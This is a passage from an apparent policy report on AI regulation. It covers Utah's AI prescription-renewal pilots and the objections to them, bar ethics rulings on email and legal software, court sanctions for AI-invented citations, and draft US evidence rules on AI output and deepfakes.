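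The office had no robust evidence of benefits at that point because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Supporters often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicine as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. That share includes people who can't afford the drug, so faster renewals could help with only part of it.

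### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, eight doctors and three physician assistants on the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's suspension. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

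The state refused the next day. Its officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot already met the standard of care, because a doctor reviewed every refill. They did not dispute that they had left the board out, and they offered to involve it more in the future.

Their argument about the standard of care was reasonable in April, but it will not apply in the second phase, when pharmacies can fill renewals that no doctor has yet seen. The American College of Physicians focused on that phase in its letter to the board and warned that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to use independently.

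The two sides also disagree about what an ordinary refill involves. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) dated 6 May, the office argued that practice often falls short of the board's description. Clinicians covering for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The office admitted that national data on how closely clinicians review refills are limited, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The office's argument weakens the board's claim about current practice, but it doesn't show that the AI does as well as a busy doctor.

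Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing anything. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full record may show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a bad reaction to a drug. The office decided not to require this, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline.

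The office thought this was safe enough because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. But the first screening had evidently missed some drugs that need monitoring. In the same memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring current laboratory results before the system renewed apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting. It also wanted a blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

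Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised the inclusion of several of these drugs. The office drew up its safeguards with clinical experts, and it largely accepted the criticism. The state later told the medical board that it had removed one drug from the list, presumably flecainide, and Fierce Healthcare now counts 191 drugs on it. If a board had seen the list before launch, it might have caught the problem four months earlier, and fixing it would not have required a suspension.

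Liability was another weakness. Patients can still sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed to remove the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

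### Expansion since July 2026

The Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase in July. On 5 October the state announced three more pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review.

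The acne pilot goes furthest because it allows Nolla Health's AI to write a patient's first prescription, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). In April, state officials had reassured the medical board that Doctronic's system could not start new prescriptions. Six months later, with at most three months' experience of renewals that no doctor approves in advance, they allowed Nolla's system to do so. Acne is less dangerous than heart disease, but a first prescription, unlike a refill, requires a diagnosis.

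The state learned some things from the first pilot. Doctronic's evaluation began months after launch, but the state announced outside evaluators together with the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). It has also set up a joint working group with the medical board and asked the board to help assess about 40 further proposals.

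The start of the twelve-month period also changed. Doctronic's began on the day the last party signed, so more than two months had passed by the time the state announced the pilot. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's begins when its product becomes available to customers. Nolla's agreement is less favourable to patients in one respect, because the clause that preserves their right to sue mentions only physical harm, while Doctronic's covers harm of any kind.

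Officials have also asked the medical board to compare four models that could replace the waivers: AI that works under a doctor's supervision, a licence that follows a "digital residency", approval based on clinical trials, and monitoring throughout a system's life. Each would require the state to decide how much evidence is enough, which the Doctronic agreement left open.

Doctronic's permission expired on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted its single extension, which could run no later than October 2027. Even with the extension, the company may have little time left for the third phase, the only one in which doctors check just a sample. Pavelle has described repeat use as "off the charts", and if the third phase brings in many more patients, the state may find the permission hard to withdraw, as DEA did with its telemedicine waiver. With only a few hundred patients, the state could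 still end the pilot without disrupting much care.

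## Lawyers' rules on email, legal software and generative AI

Utah had to suspend some of its rules before an AI system could renew prescriptions. Lawyers have rarely made special arrangements for a new technology, and have usually asked whether their existing rules cover it. In the 1990s some state bars advised lawyers to avoid ordinary email because of their duty of confidentiality, and in 1999 a Texas court ruled that a popular legal software package amounted to the unlicensed practice of law. Since 2023 courts and bar associations have mostly relied on lawyers' existing duties to deal with AI systems that invent cases.

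### Email and the duty of confidentiality

In the mid-1990s a South Carolina lawyer with a physical disability wanted to run a law office through an online service. Nobody offered such a thing yet, so the lawyer asked the state bar's ethics committee whether it would be allowed. The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 94-27* found that an electronic office did not in itself break any rule. But because the service's operators could read whatever passed through it, the committee advised that emailing a client might breach the duty of confidentiality unless the lawyer could be certain the messages were private or the client expressly waived the protection.

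Iowa's board of professional ethics took a similar position in August 1996. It told lawyers to encrypt their email or get the client's written consent, according to Harris's *E-mail Privacy* (1999). The requirement covered sensitive material, according to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Ethics* (2000).

Both bodies measured email against perfect privacy, which no other way of reaching a client offered. Phone calls could be tapped, couriers reserved the right to open packages, and faxes sometimes went to the wrong office. Krakaur (1998) argued in *Treat E-Mail Like Other Communications* that people worried more about email than about these other methods mainly because it was new.

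The South Carolina committee had also picked a poor comparison. It found no authority on email, so it relied on opinions about mobile phones, whose calls anyone with the right scanner could overhear. Email travelled mostly over telephone lines, so intercepting it in transit required an illegal wiretap. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* No. 96-10, which came out in May 1997 despite its number, rejected the South Carolina and Iowa opinions on this ground. The Illinois committee did take the risks of new technology seriously, and in 1990 it had warned lawyers against discussing confidential matters on mobile phones.

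South Carolina reversed itself in June 1997. In *Ethics Advisory Opinion 97-08*, the committee explained that technology and the law had changed since its first opinion. But the statute it relied on, which makes intercepting email a crime, dated from 1986, and Congress had last amended it in 1994, before the first opinion came out. Two court rulings from 1995 were new. The larger change, which the committee mentioned first, was probably that email had become commonplace.

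The restrictive opinions also gave little weight to what clients would lose. Encryption was awkward to use in the 1990s, and Krakaur pointed out that legal aid offices could barely afford basic equipment, while some of their clients could read email only at a public library. Large clients wanted email too, and Microsoft refused to hire law firms that did not use it, according to Colorado Legal Ethics' *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (2017).

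In Formal Opinion 99-413, published on 10 March 1999, the American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that lawyers could usually send client information by unencrypted email because they could reasonably expect it to stay private. The committee considered the risks no greater than those of post, telephone or fax. For highly sensitive matters, it said, lawyers should ask the client and follow the client's instructions. Most state bars that had considered the question already agreed, although Pennsylvania's still wanted lawyers to obtain consent and North Carolina's wanted them to warn clients.

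The early mistake was fairly easy to correct. South Carolina's committee only gave advice and could not discipline anyone, and it changed its mind in about two and a half years. Iowa took about a year to let lawyers and clients agree on their own level of protection. Some lawyers presumably put off using email in the meantime, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

In May 2017 the ABA's committee returned to the subject in Formal Opinion 477, which it revised eight days later as 477R. Under the new opinion, lawyers may sometimes have to encrypt email. Above the Law's *When It Comes to Cybersecurity Solos Need Best Practices Not Ethics* (2017) called this a "sharp departure" from the 1999 opinion. The ethics lawyer Charles Luce, on his blog Colorado Legal Ethics, considered the 1999 opinion correct for its time. He had written in 2003 that the answer should change if email became easier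 to intercept or encryption became easier to use.

The 2017 opinion supports Iowa's position more than South Carolina's. Iowa's board was right that some client information needs encryption, but it asked for encryption when few clients could manage it. The ABA committee still did not require encryption for routine messages, and it rejected fixed lists of security measures. It wanted lawyers to assess the risks of each kind of communication and keep updating their precautions.

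In the 1990s, both sides focused more on interception than on other dangers. Harris warned that email leaves a casually worded record that can last for years. Above the Law described one firm that lost three weeks to ransomware and another that wired several hundred thousand dollars of a client's money to a fake account. Encrypting messages in transit would probably have prevented neither. The permissive rule may still have caused harm, because clients might never find out that someone had secretly read their email.

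### The Texas ban on Quicken Family Lawyer

Quicken Family Lawyer was a consumer program from Parsons Technology, an Iowa company. StudyBuddy Pro's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc* describes how the program interviewed users, chose a suitable legal form from about 100, including wills, leases and divorce papers, and helped them fill it in according to their state's law.

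Texas had banned unlicensed legal practice since the Depression. The state's supreme court appointed a committee of six lawyers and three lay members to enforce the ban (Quimbee, *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*). The committee sued Parsons Technology, and on 22 January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, barred the company from distributing its legal software program (Oakes, 1999, *Texas Judge Bans Law Software*).

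The court reasoned that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill and knowledge, and so counts as practising law (Casebriefs). On that reasoning, the quality of the advice did not matter. A statute from the 1930s therefore worked as a pre-deployment ban on interactive legal software, although its drafters could not have had such software in mind.

The ban had a reasonable purpose. A family may discover a defect in a will made with software only after the person who made it has died, when it is too late to fix. A lawyer might notice a stepchild or a house in another state that the program's questions didn't cover. But without the software, many buyers would have used a printed book of forms or nothing, rather than a lawyer. An interviewee in Fortune's *Can Software Practice Law* (2011) said self-help law books have been around for as long as lawyers.

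The Texas legislature amended the law within months to permit such products, and an appeals court set the ruling aside later in 1999. Section 81.101 of the Texas Government Code now exempts legal software if it carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

Texas moved much faster than Congress did on telemedicine or Parliament has on embryo research. One likely reason is that the ban took away a program people could already buy, whereas the people who lost most from the rule against prescribing by video had never had the service. The company also had a strong interest in changing the law, which required only a short exemption.

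The Texas exemption applied only in Texas. A later decision in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence. According to FindLaw's *Software Provider Liable for Unauthorized Practice of Law in Ninth Circuit*, the seller had compared its service to a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer", and the software did much more than clerical work. A disclaimer would have addressed the advertising, but the court also objected to what the program did. Today's chatbots go much further, since they can draft an argument for a user's particular case. In states without a clear exemption, they could fall under rules that were not written for them, and a bar would have no licensed person to discipline.

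### Invented citations and existing duties

The best-known failure of legal AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case in which two lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts have since quoted this line to other lawyers.

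Federal Rule 11 already makes the person who signs a filing responsible for checking it, so Castel didn't need a special rule on AI. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided checking and had then misled the court.

Some judges imposed further requirements. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order, which is a judge's general instruction for all their cases. It required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked any text it generated. Other judges then issued their own orders, so a lawyer could face different requirements in neighbouring courtrooms.

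The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a court-wide certification rule in late 2023. It dropped the proposal in 2024 after mostly critical comments from lawyers. The usual objection was that lawyers already make the same promise when they sign a filing. Such a rule is also hard to apply once search engines and word processors include generative AI, because lawyers may not know they have used it.

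In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI, including competence, confidentiality, candour to the court, supervision and reasonable fees. Managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they enter confidential information into a tool that may learn from it. Iowa had a similar requirement in 1996, but the concern now is that the system will later reveal the information to someone else.

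This approach has clear advantages, because the duties applied from the day ChatGPT appeared and cover products sold specifically to lawyers, which a ban on chatbots might miss. In an early test, such products gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) repeats. In April 2026 a lawyer before the Sixth Circuit admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of Westlaw, and had the same duty to check its answers as a lawyer using ChatGPT.

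### How many cases, and what the courts did

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept the standard count of court cases involving AI-invented material since April 2025. It stood at 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction from court documents. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, and he uses his own judgment to add some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

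The list therefore includes only cases that courts noticed and wrote about. It covers the US best because American court records are easier to get. Britain has its own tracker, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's list on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, 587 involved lawyers. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of these, or about 20%. In 158 of the 587, the lawyer had to pay money. The median amount, which combines penalties with orders to pay the other side's legal fees, was $3,000. Many of the rest ended with a warning or an order to explain.

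Some of the better-known cases went further.

| Case | Outcome | What the court held against the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Suspended for a year and a day, of which 90 days served | Found the problem before a hearing, said nothing, then blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest American figure | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they supported |
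| *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, Mississippi, December 2025 | Removed from the case, fined, ordered to audit all past filings | Same firm or lawyer had admitted misusing AI in five other cases |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not open about what had happened |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each, six-month suspension from that court, two years of certificates from the firm | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the filing |

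In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*). A federal judge in New York ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, a sanction that can hurt the client as much as the lawyer. The judge then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered the citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

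In several of these cases, the court punished the lawyers for how they responded to the error as much as for the error itself. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits both wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest earlier. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit a mistake once someone has caught it, but does less to make them check before they file.

### Do the penalties deter lawyers?

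Lawyers kept making similar mistakes after *Mata*. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against such mistakes. In 2025, when Charlotin's list stood at 116 cases, he called that hope naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*).

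These numbers show that punishment did not stop the problem from growing, but not that it had no effect. Deterrence would lower the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented cases, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. AI use has certainly grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain a fifteenfold rise in cases between 2024 and 2025. Judges and opposing lawyers had probably also learned to look for fake citations.

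The worldwide figures have recently begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert's article appeared. The latest figures will rise as Charlotin finds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those cases must date from before October. The drop since the start of the year still looks real.

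Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the reduction in fake citations. If that is right, the technology has done more than the penalties, and existing duties deserve less credit. Better models should reduce cases by roughly the same proportion among lawyers and people who represent themselves, while professional discipline should mainly affect lawyers. Charlotin's data record who made each filing, so researchers could test his explanation by comparing the two groups quarter by quarter.

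The usual penalty is also too small to change much by itself. If checking the citations in a brief takes three hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, skipping the check saves $900. A $3,000 penalty outweighs that only if the chance of getting caught is above 30%. Public embarrassment and the risk of losing clients surely matter more to most lawyers, but neither deters a lawyer who trusts the tool and sees no risk in skipping the check.

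Training doesn't reliably solve this either. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed quotations that did not exist. The firm had a written policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. When the error came to light, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court made him pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

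Fewer fake citations may not mean fewer errors. Hicks reports research in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that another court had set aside. A judge can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but may never notice a good argument that the lawyer left out. Existing duties cover these errors too, since a competent lawyer should catch them, but a court is much less likely to discover and punish them. Charlotin's count could therefore keep falling while clients are no better off.

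Checking citations when a document is filed seems a more promising way to deal with invented cases than larger fines. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. As quoted by UNC Law Library, the rule applies whether or not anyone used AI. It still relies on the filer's word, but courts could check the citations with software. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million real ones. The service can't tell whether a real case supports the argument, so someone still has to read the case.

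### Litigants without a lawyer

Of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's analysis, 885, or 59%, involved people representing themselves. The ABA's opinion does not apply to them, and they have no licence to lose and no professional duty of competence. Federal judges can still penalise them for false filings under Rule 11, but judges tend to start gently. Charlotin's list shows that in December 2025 one such litigant received a warning in Kansas, another was admonished in Nevada, and a third was ordered to explain in Illinois. In the same month, a Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the bar.

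Leniency makes sense because these litigants often can't afford a lawyer and can't easily judge what a chatbot tells them. But leniency leaves the other side paying its lawyers to search for cases that don't exist, and does little to stop others from making the same mistake. A heavy fine would be hard on someone who may already have lost a good claim by relying on bad advice.

The argument that existing duties suffice therefore applies only to lawyers, who account for a minority of the known cases. The Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule would also have covered unrepresented people. A certificate might have helped them, since many have probably never read Rule 11 or heard that chatbots invent cases, but a plain warning on the court's filing page could tell them the same thing. If the court also checked each citation against a free database when the document arrived, it could return the filing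 with doubtful cases marked before the opponent or the judge had spent any time on it. Because the database would have gaps, particularly in state court records, the court should ask the litigant about a missing case rather than reject the filing.

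## Draft US evidence rules for AI output and deepfakes

Judges could handle invented citations under existing rules partly because anyone can look up a case. A facial recognition match or a disputed video is much harder to check. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US federal courts' evidence rules, has worked on two possible new rules since 2023 and set them out in its report of 17 May.

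Rule 707 would test the reliability of AI output that a party offers without an expert. Rule 901(c) would deal with deepfakes, meaning recordings, images or documents fabricated with AI and presented as real. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, but it has never published Rule 901(c), which it is keeping on standby.

### How AI output can avoid the test for experts

Under Rule 702, a party who calls an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. If the expert relied on an AI system, the judge examines that too.

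The rule applies to witnesses, so it does not cover software. A police employee who knows nothing about how a facial recognition program works can run a photograph through it and tell the jury about the match. A party can also offer computer output with a written certificate instead of a witness. In both cases the judge may ask only whether the output is authentic, and the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the output is what the party says it is.

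The hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, gave the committee an example involving Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert. But if an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships between people, it is doing work for which a human analyst would have to meet Rule 702. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, confirmed that a judge could currently admit the AI tool's conclusion through an ordinary witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

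### Rule 707 and the objections to it

The published version of Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

When the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules met in November 2025, almost three months into the comment period, nobody had commented on the proposed rule. By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments and held two hearings. Three comments supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

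Some opponents thought the rule premature. The Department of Justice told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that it would prefer to have no Rule 707. It also considered the rule unnecessary, because judges can already use Rule 611 to control how parties present evidence, and can require an expert when they see a need.

Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Owens said that federal defenders were seeing this kind of evidence.

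Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements and defenders' clients would benefit from them. The defenders have the better argument on redundancy, because a judge who can demand an expert may not do so, particularly if the defence lawyer doesn't know enough about the software to object. Their evidence on urgency is weaker, because they offered examples but no count.

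Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover emails and faxes. Some feared that the draft rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert by showing them how to do it, while others thought that requiring an expert every time would be too strict.

The committee considered three redrafts in May 2026 and preferred the middle one.

| | Published version, August 2025 | Preferred redraft, May 2026 |
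|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of "artificial intelligence", as a 2020 federal law defines it |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required, but in exceptional cases other proof will do |
| Advance notice to the other side | Only in the commentary | Required |

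The redraft would probably change less than its length suggests. In most cases a party would still need an expert, as Rule 702 already requires when a witness gives the same opinion in person. The exception is for systems with a low error rate in convincing validation tests, and it may matter more as testing improves. For now, the commentary predicts that the standards will be "impossible to meet" without an expert in ordinary cases.

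The definition of AI may cause more trouble. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so the drafters had to exempt map software. The Justice Department uses a different definition and doubted that judges would agree on which technologies to exempt. Like the fertilisation test in the embryo laws, a definition of AI ties the rule to the technology that existed when the rule was written.

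The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agreed that the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but on 7 May it decided not to start one. It would first put the redraft to technical experts and trial lawyers in October, as suggested by Judge James Dever, who chairs its parent body, the Standing Committee. Testimony prepared for the advisory committee in January had argued that judges' growing experience would improve the rule. That is a fair reason to wait, but judges gain experience of the problem only when someone objects to the evidence.

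### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

Rule 901 sets a low standard for authenticating evidence, which made sense when most people could not fabricate a convincing recording. The draft keeps that standard for ordinary cases and adds two steps for deepfake claims.

A party who claims that an item is a deepfake must offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of it. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The challenger must normally give notice before the trial.

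Suppose a builder sues a customer and offers a recording of a phone call in which the customer promises to pay $80,000. A mutual friend testifies that the voice is the customer's. The customer says the recording is a deepfake.

Under the existing rule, the friend's testimony is enough for the jury to hear the recording. The same is true under the draft if the customer only claims that the recording is fake. But if he produces a hospital record showing that he was under anaesthetic at the time stamped on the file, a reasonable person could conclude that the recording is fake, and the builder has to prove that it is genuine. The friend's testimony will ordinarily no longer be enough, since a good imitation would fool the friend too. If the builder brings in the phone and the phone company's records show that the call took place the evening before, the judge may decide that the time stamp was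 wrong and admit the recording. If the judge thinks the recording is as likely to be fake as genuine, the jury does not hear it.

| Evidence | Existing Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer only says "deepfake"; friend recognises the voice | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
| Customer has the hospital record; friend recognises the voice | Jury hears it | Judge probably excludes it |
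| Customer has the hospital record; builder has the phone and call records | Jury hears it | Judge probably admits it |

In the last case, the customer can still tell the jury that the recording is fake, just as a defendant can dispute a confession before the jury after the judge has found it voluntary.

Courts already apply something like the first step. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her in her sleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the decision to admit it.

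The second step is the main change, and courts currently disagree about it. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and the dissent objected that the majority was making parties prove every recording genuine. Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's drafts as its reporter, thought Rule 901(c) would change both results.

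The draft would also exclude some genuine recordings. In *Amyda*, if the defendant had produced real evidence of fabrication, prosecutors without the original device would have had to rely on the victim's identification and the details in the video. That might still have persuaded a judge, but according to the draft's commentary, a witness's knowledge will not ordinarily be enough.

Much therefore depends on how hard the first step is. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, suggested that a defendant might pass it fairly easily, for example with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the evidence sufficient. If Furman is right, prosecutors could face routine challenges and have to hire experts for many recordings, as the Justice Department warned. But Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the department, also asked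 how anyone could pass the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that the circumstances, such as the device a recording came from, may reveal a fake. The hospital record in the example is evidence of this kind, and it requires no detection software.

Anyone can also use the existence of deepfakes to cast doubt on genuine evidence (the "liar's dividend"). The draft leaves this to existing law. In one New York case, a federal court set aside a judgment for the defence after the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

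### Fifteen judges out of 931

The committee kept Rule 901(c) in reserve mainly because it found few cases. It had asked the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, to survey every federal trial judge. About 45% replied, and 15 of those 931 judges (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

The survey gave some support to both sides. Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% would require some initial showing before investigating one, as the draft does. This suggests that most would take the draft's first step without a new rule. But a narrow majority of the same group thought the rules should change to address deepfakes.

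Several committee members saw no need to hurry. One pointed out that courts have dealt with forgeries for a long time, and another noted that offering a fake is a crime. Furman thought deepfakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to a jury. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish the draft and get ahead of the problem.

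The 15 judges are a poor measure of how many deepfakes reach court, because a challenged recording may be genuine and the survey misses fakes that nobody challenges. One judge's reply shows how a fabrication can escape notice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the docket contains no ruling on authenticity. The fabrication became public only later, when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. It is not known whether the informant used generative AI, so the case is better evidence that courts can miss fabrications than that deepfakes are common.

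Looking only at federal courts may also miss deepfakes. Some judges have said that deepfakes have appeared in family courts, which are state courts, and UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* gives the example of someone who fakes a recording of a spouse to win custody of a child. The Justice Department was surveying administrative law judges, who hear many claims for benefits from people without lawyers, and expected results in September 2026. Those hearings seem a sensible place to look for cheap forgeries, though they offer little evidence about jury trials.

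A larger problem affects both the old rule and the draft. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, argues that the evidence rules assume people can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least notice when their judgment is unreliable. Rule 901(c) would move the decision from jurors to a judge, who may be no better at spotting a fake. Capra's defence was that judges see many cases and would gain experience. They would learn little from cases where the truth never comes out, but they can at least demand phone records and original devices before the jury sees a vivid video.

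### What a draft in reserve saves

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, criticised the decision to wait in 2024. She said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that it would leave judges without the tools they needed for at least three to five years. She wanted judges rather than juries to decide whether evidence is authentic, and said the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". Under the current draft, the judge decides once the challenger has passed the first step, which is part of what she wanted.

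The committee has replied to this kind of criticism that a finished draft would be "ready to go without delay". That is only partly true. A draft saves drafting time, and the committee had already spent six meetings on this one. But after public comment, a rule still needs approval from the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and then goes to Congress. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

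Publishing the draft of Rule 901(c) and then holding it would have saved more time. Furman suggested publishing it to gather information, but a member objected that the committee normally publishes a rule only when it is ready to propose one. Experience with Rule 707 supports Furman's idea, because six months of comments showed that the rule's key term was too broad and its exemption too vague, and the committee rewrote both. Rule 901(c) has not been through public comment, and in May members were still debating whether it should cover generative AI, all AI or every kind of forgery, so it is less ready than the committee hopes.

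The committee also has not set a trigger for acting. It will act when it "concludes that an amendment is warranted", but it has not said how many cases would persuade it, or from which courts. With a measurable condition, such as a set number of credible challenges in a repeated survey, outsiders could tell whether the committee was waiting for evidence or had put the matter aside. The count would need to include fabrications discovered after a trial, since those got past the existing rule.

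### The October symposium and the states

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, the symposium was to consider whether either rule was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable. The group represents companies and defence lawyers who would have to comply with the rules. The day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine.

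The warning doesn't seem to have sped up the rulemaking. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. For now, Rule 707 is in reserve, like Rule 901(c), although the committee first sent Rule 707 out for comment as a rule it might soon adopt.

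Delay in the federal courts also affects the states, because many model their evidence rules on the federal ones. Iowa's courts have managed with their existing rules so far. Louisiana seems to have been the first state to legislate. Its 2025 law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The law makes licensed professionals responsible, as courts have done with invented citations, and does not need to define AI. But it gives judges no new test for disputed recordings, and the duty on lawyers does not apply to a parent who brings a fake recording to a custody hearing without a lawyer.

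## Automated trading and AI in financial advice

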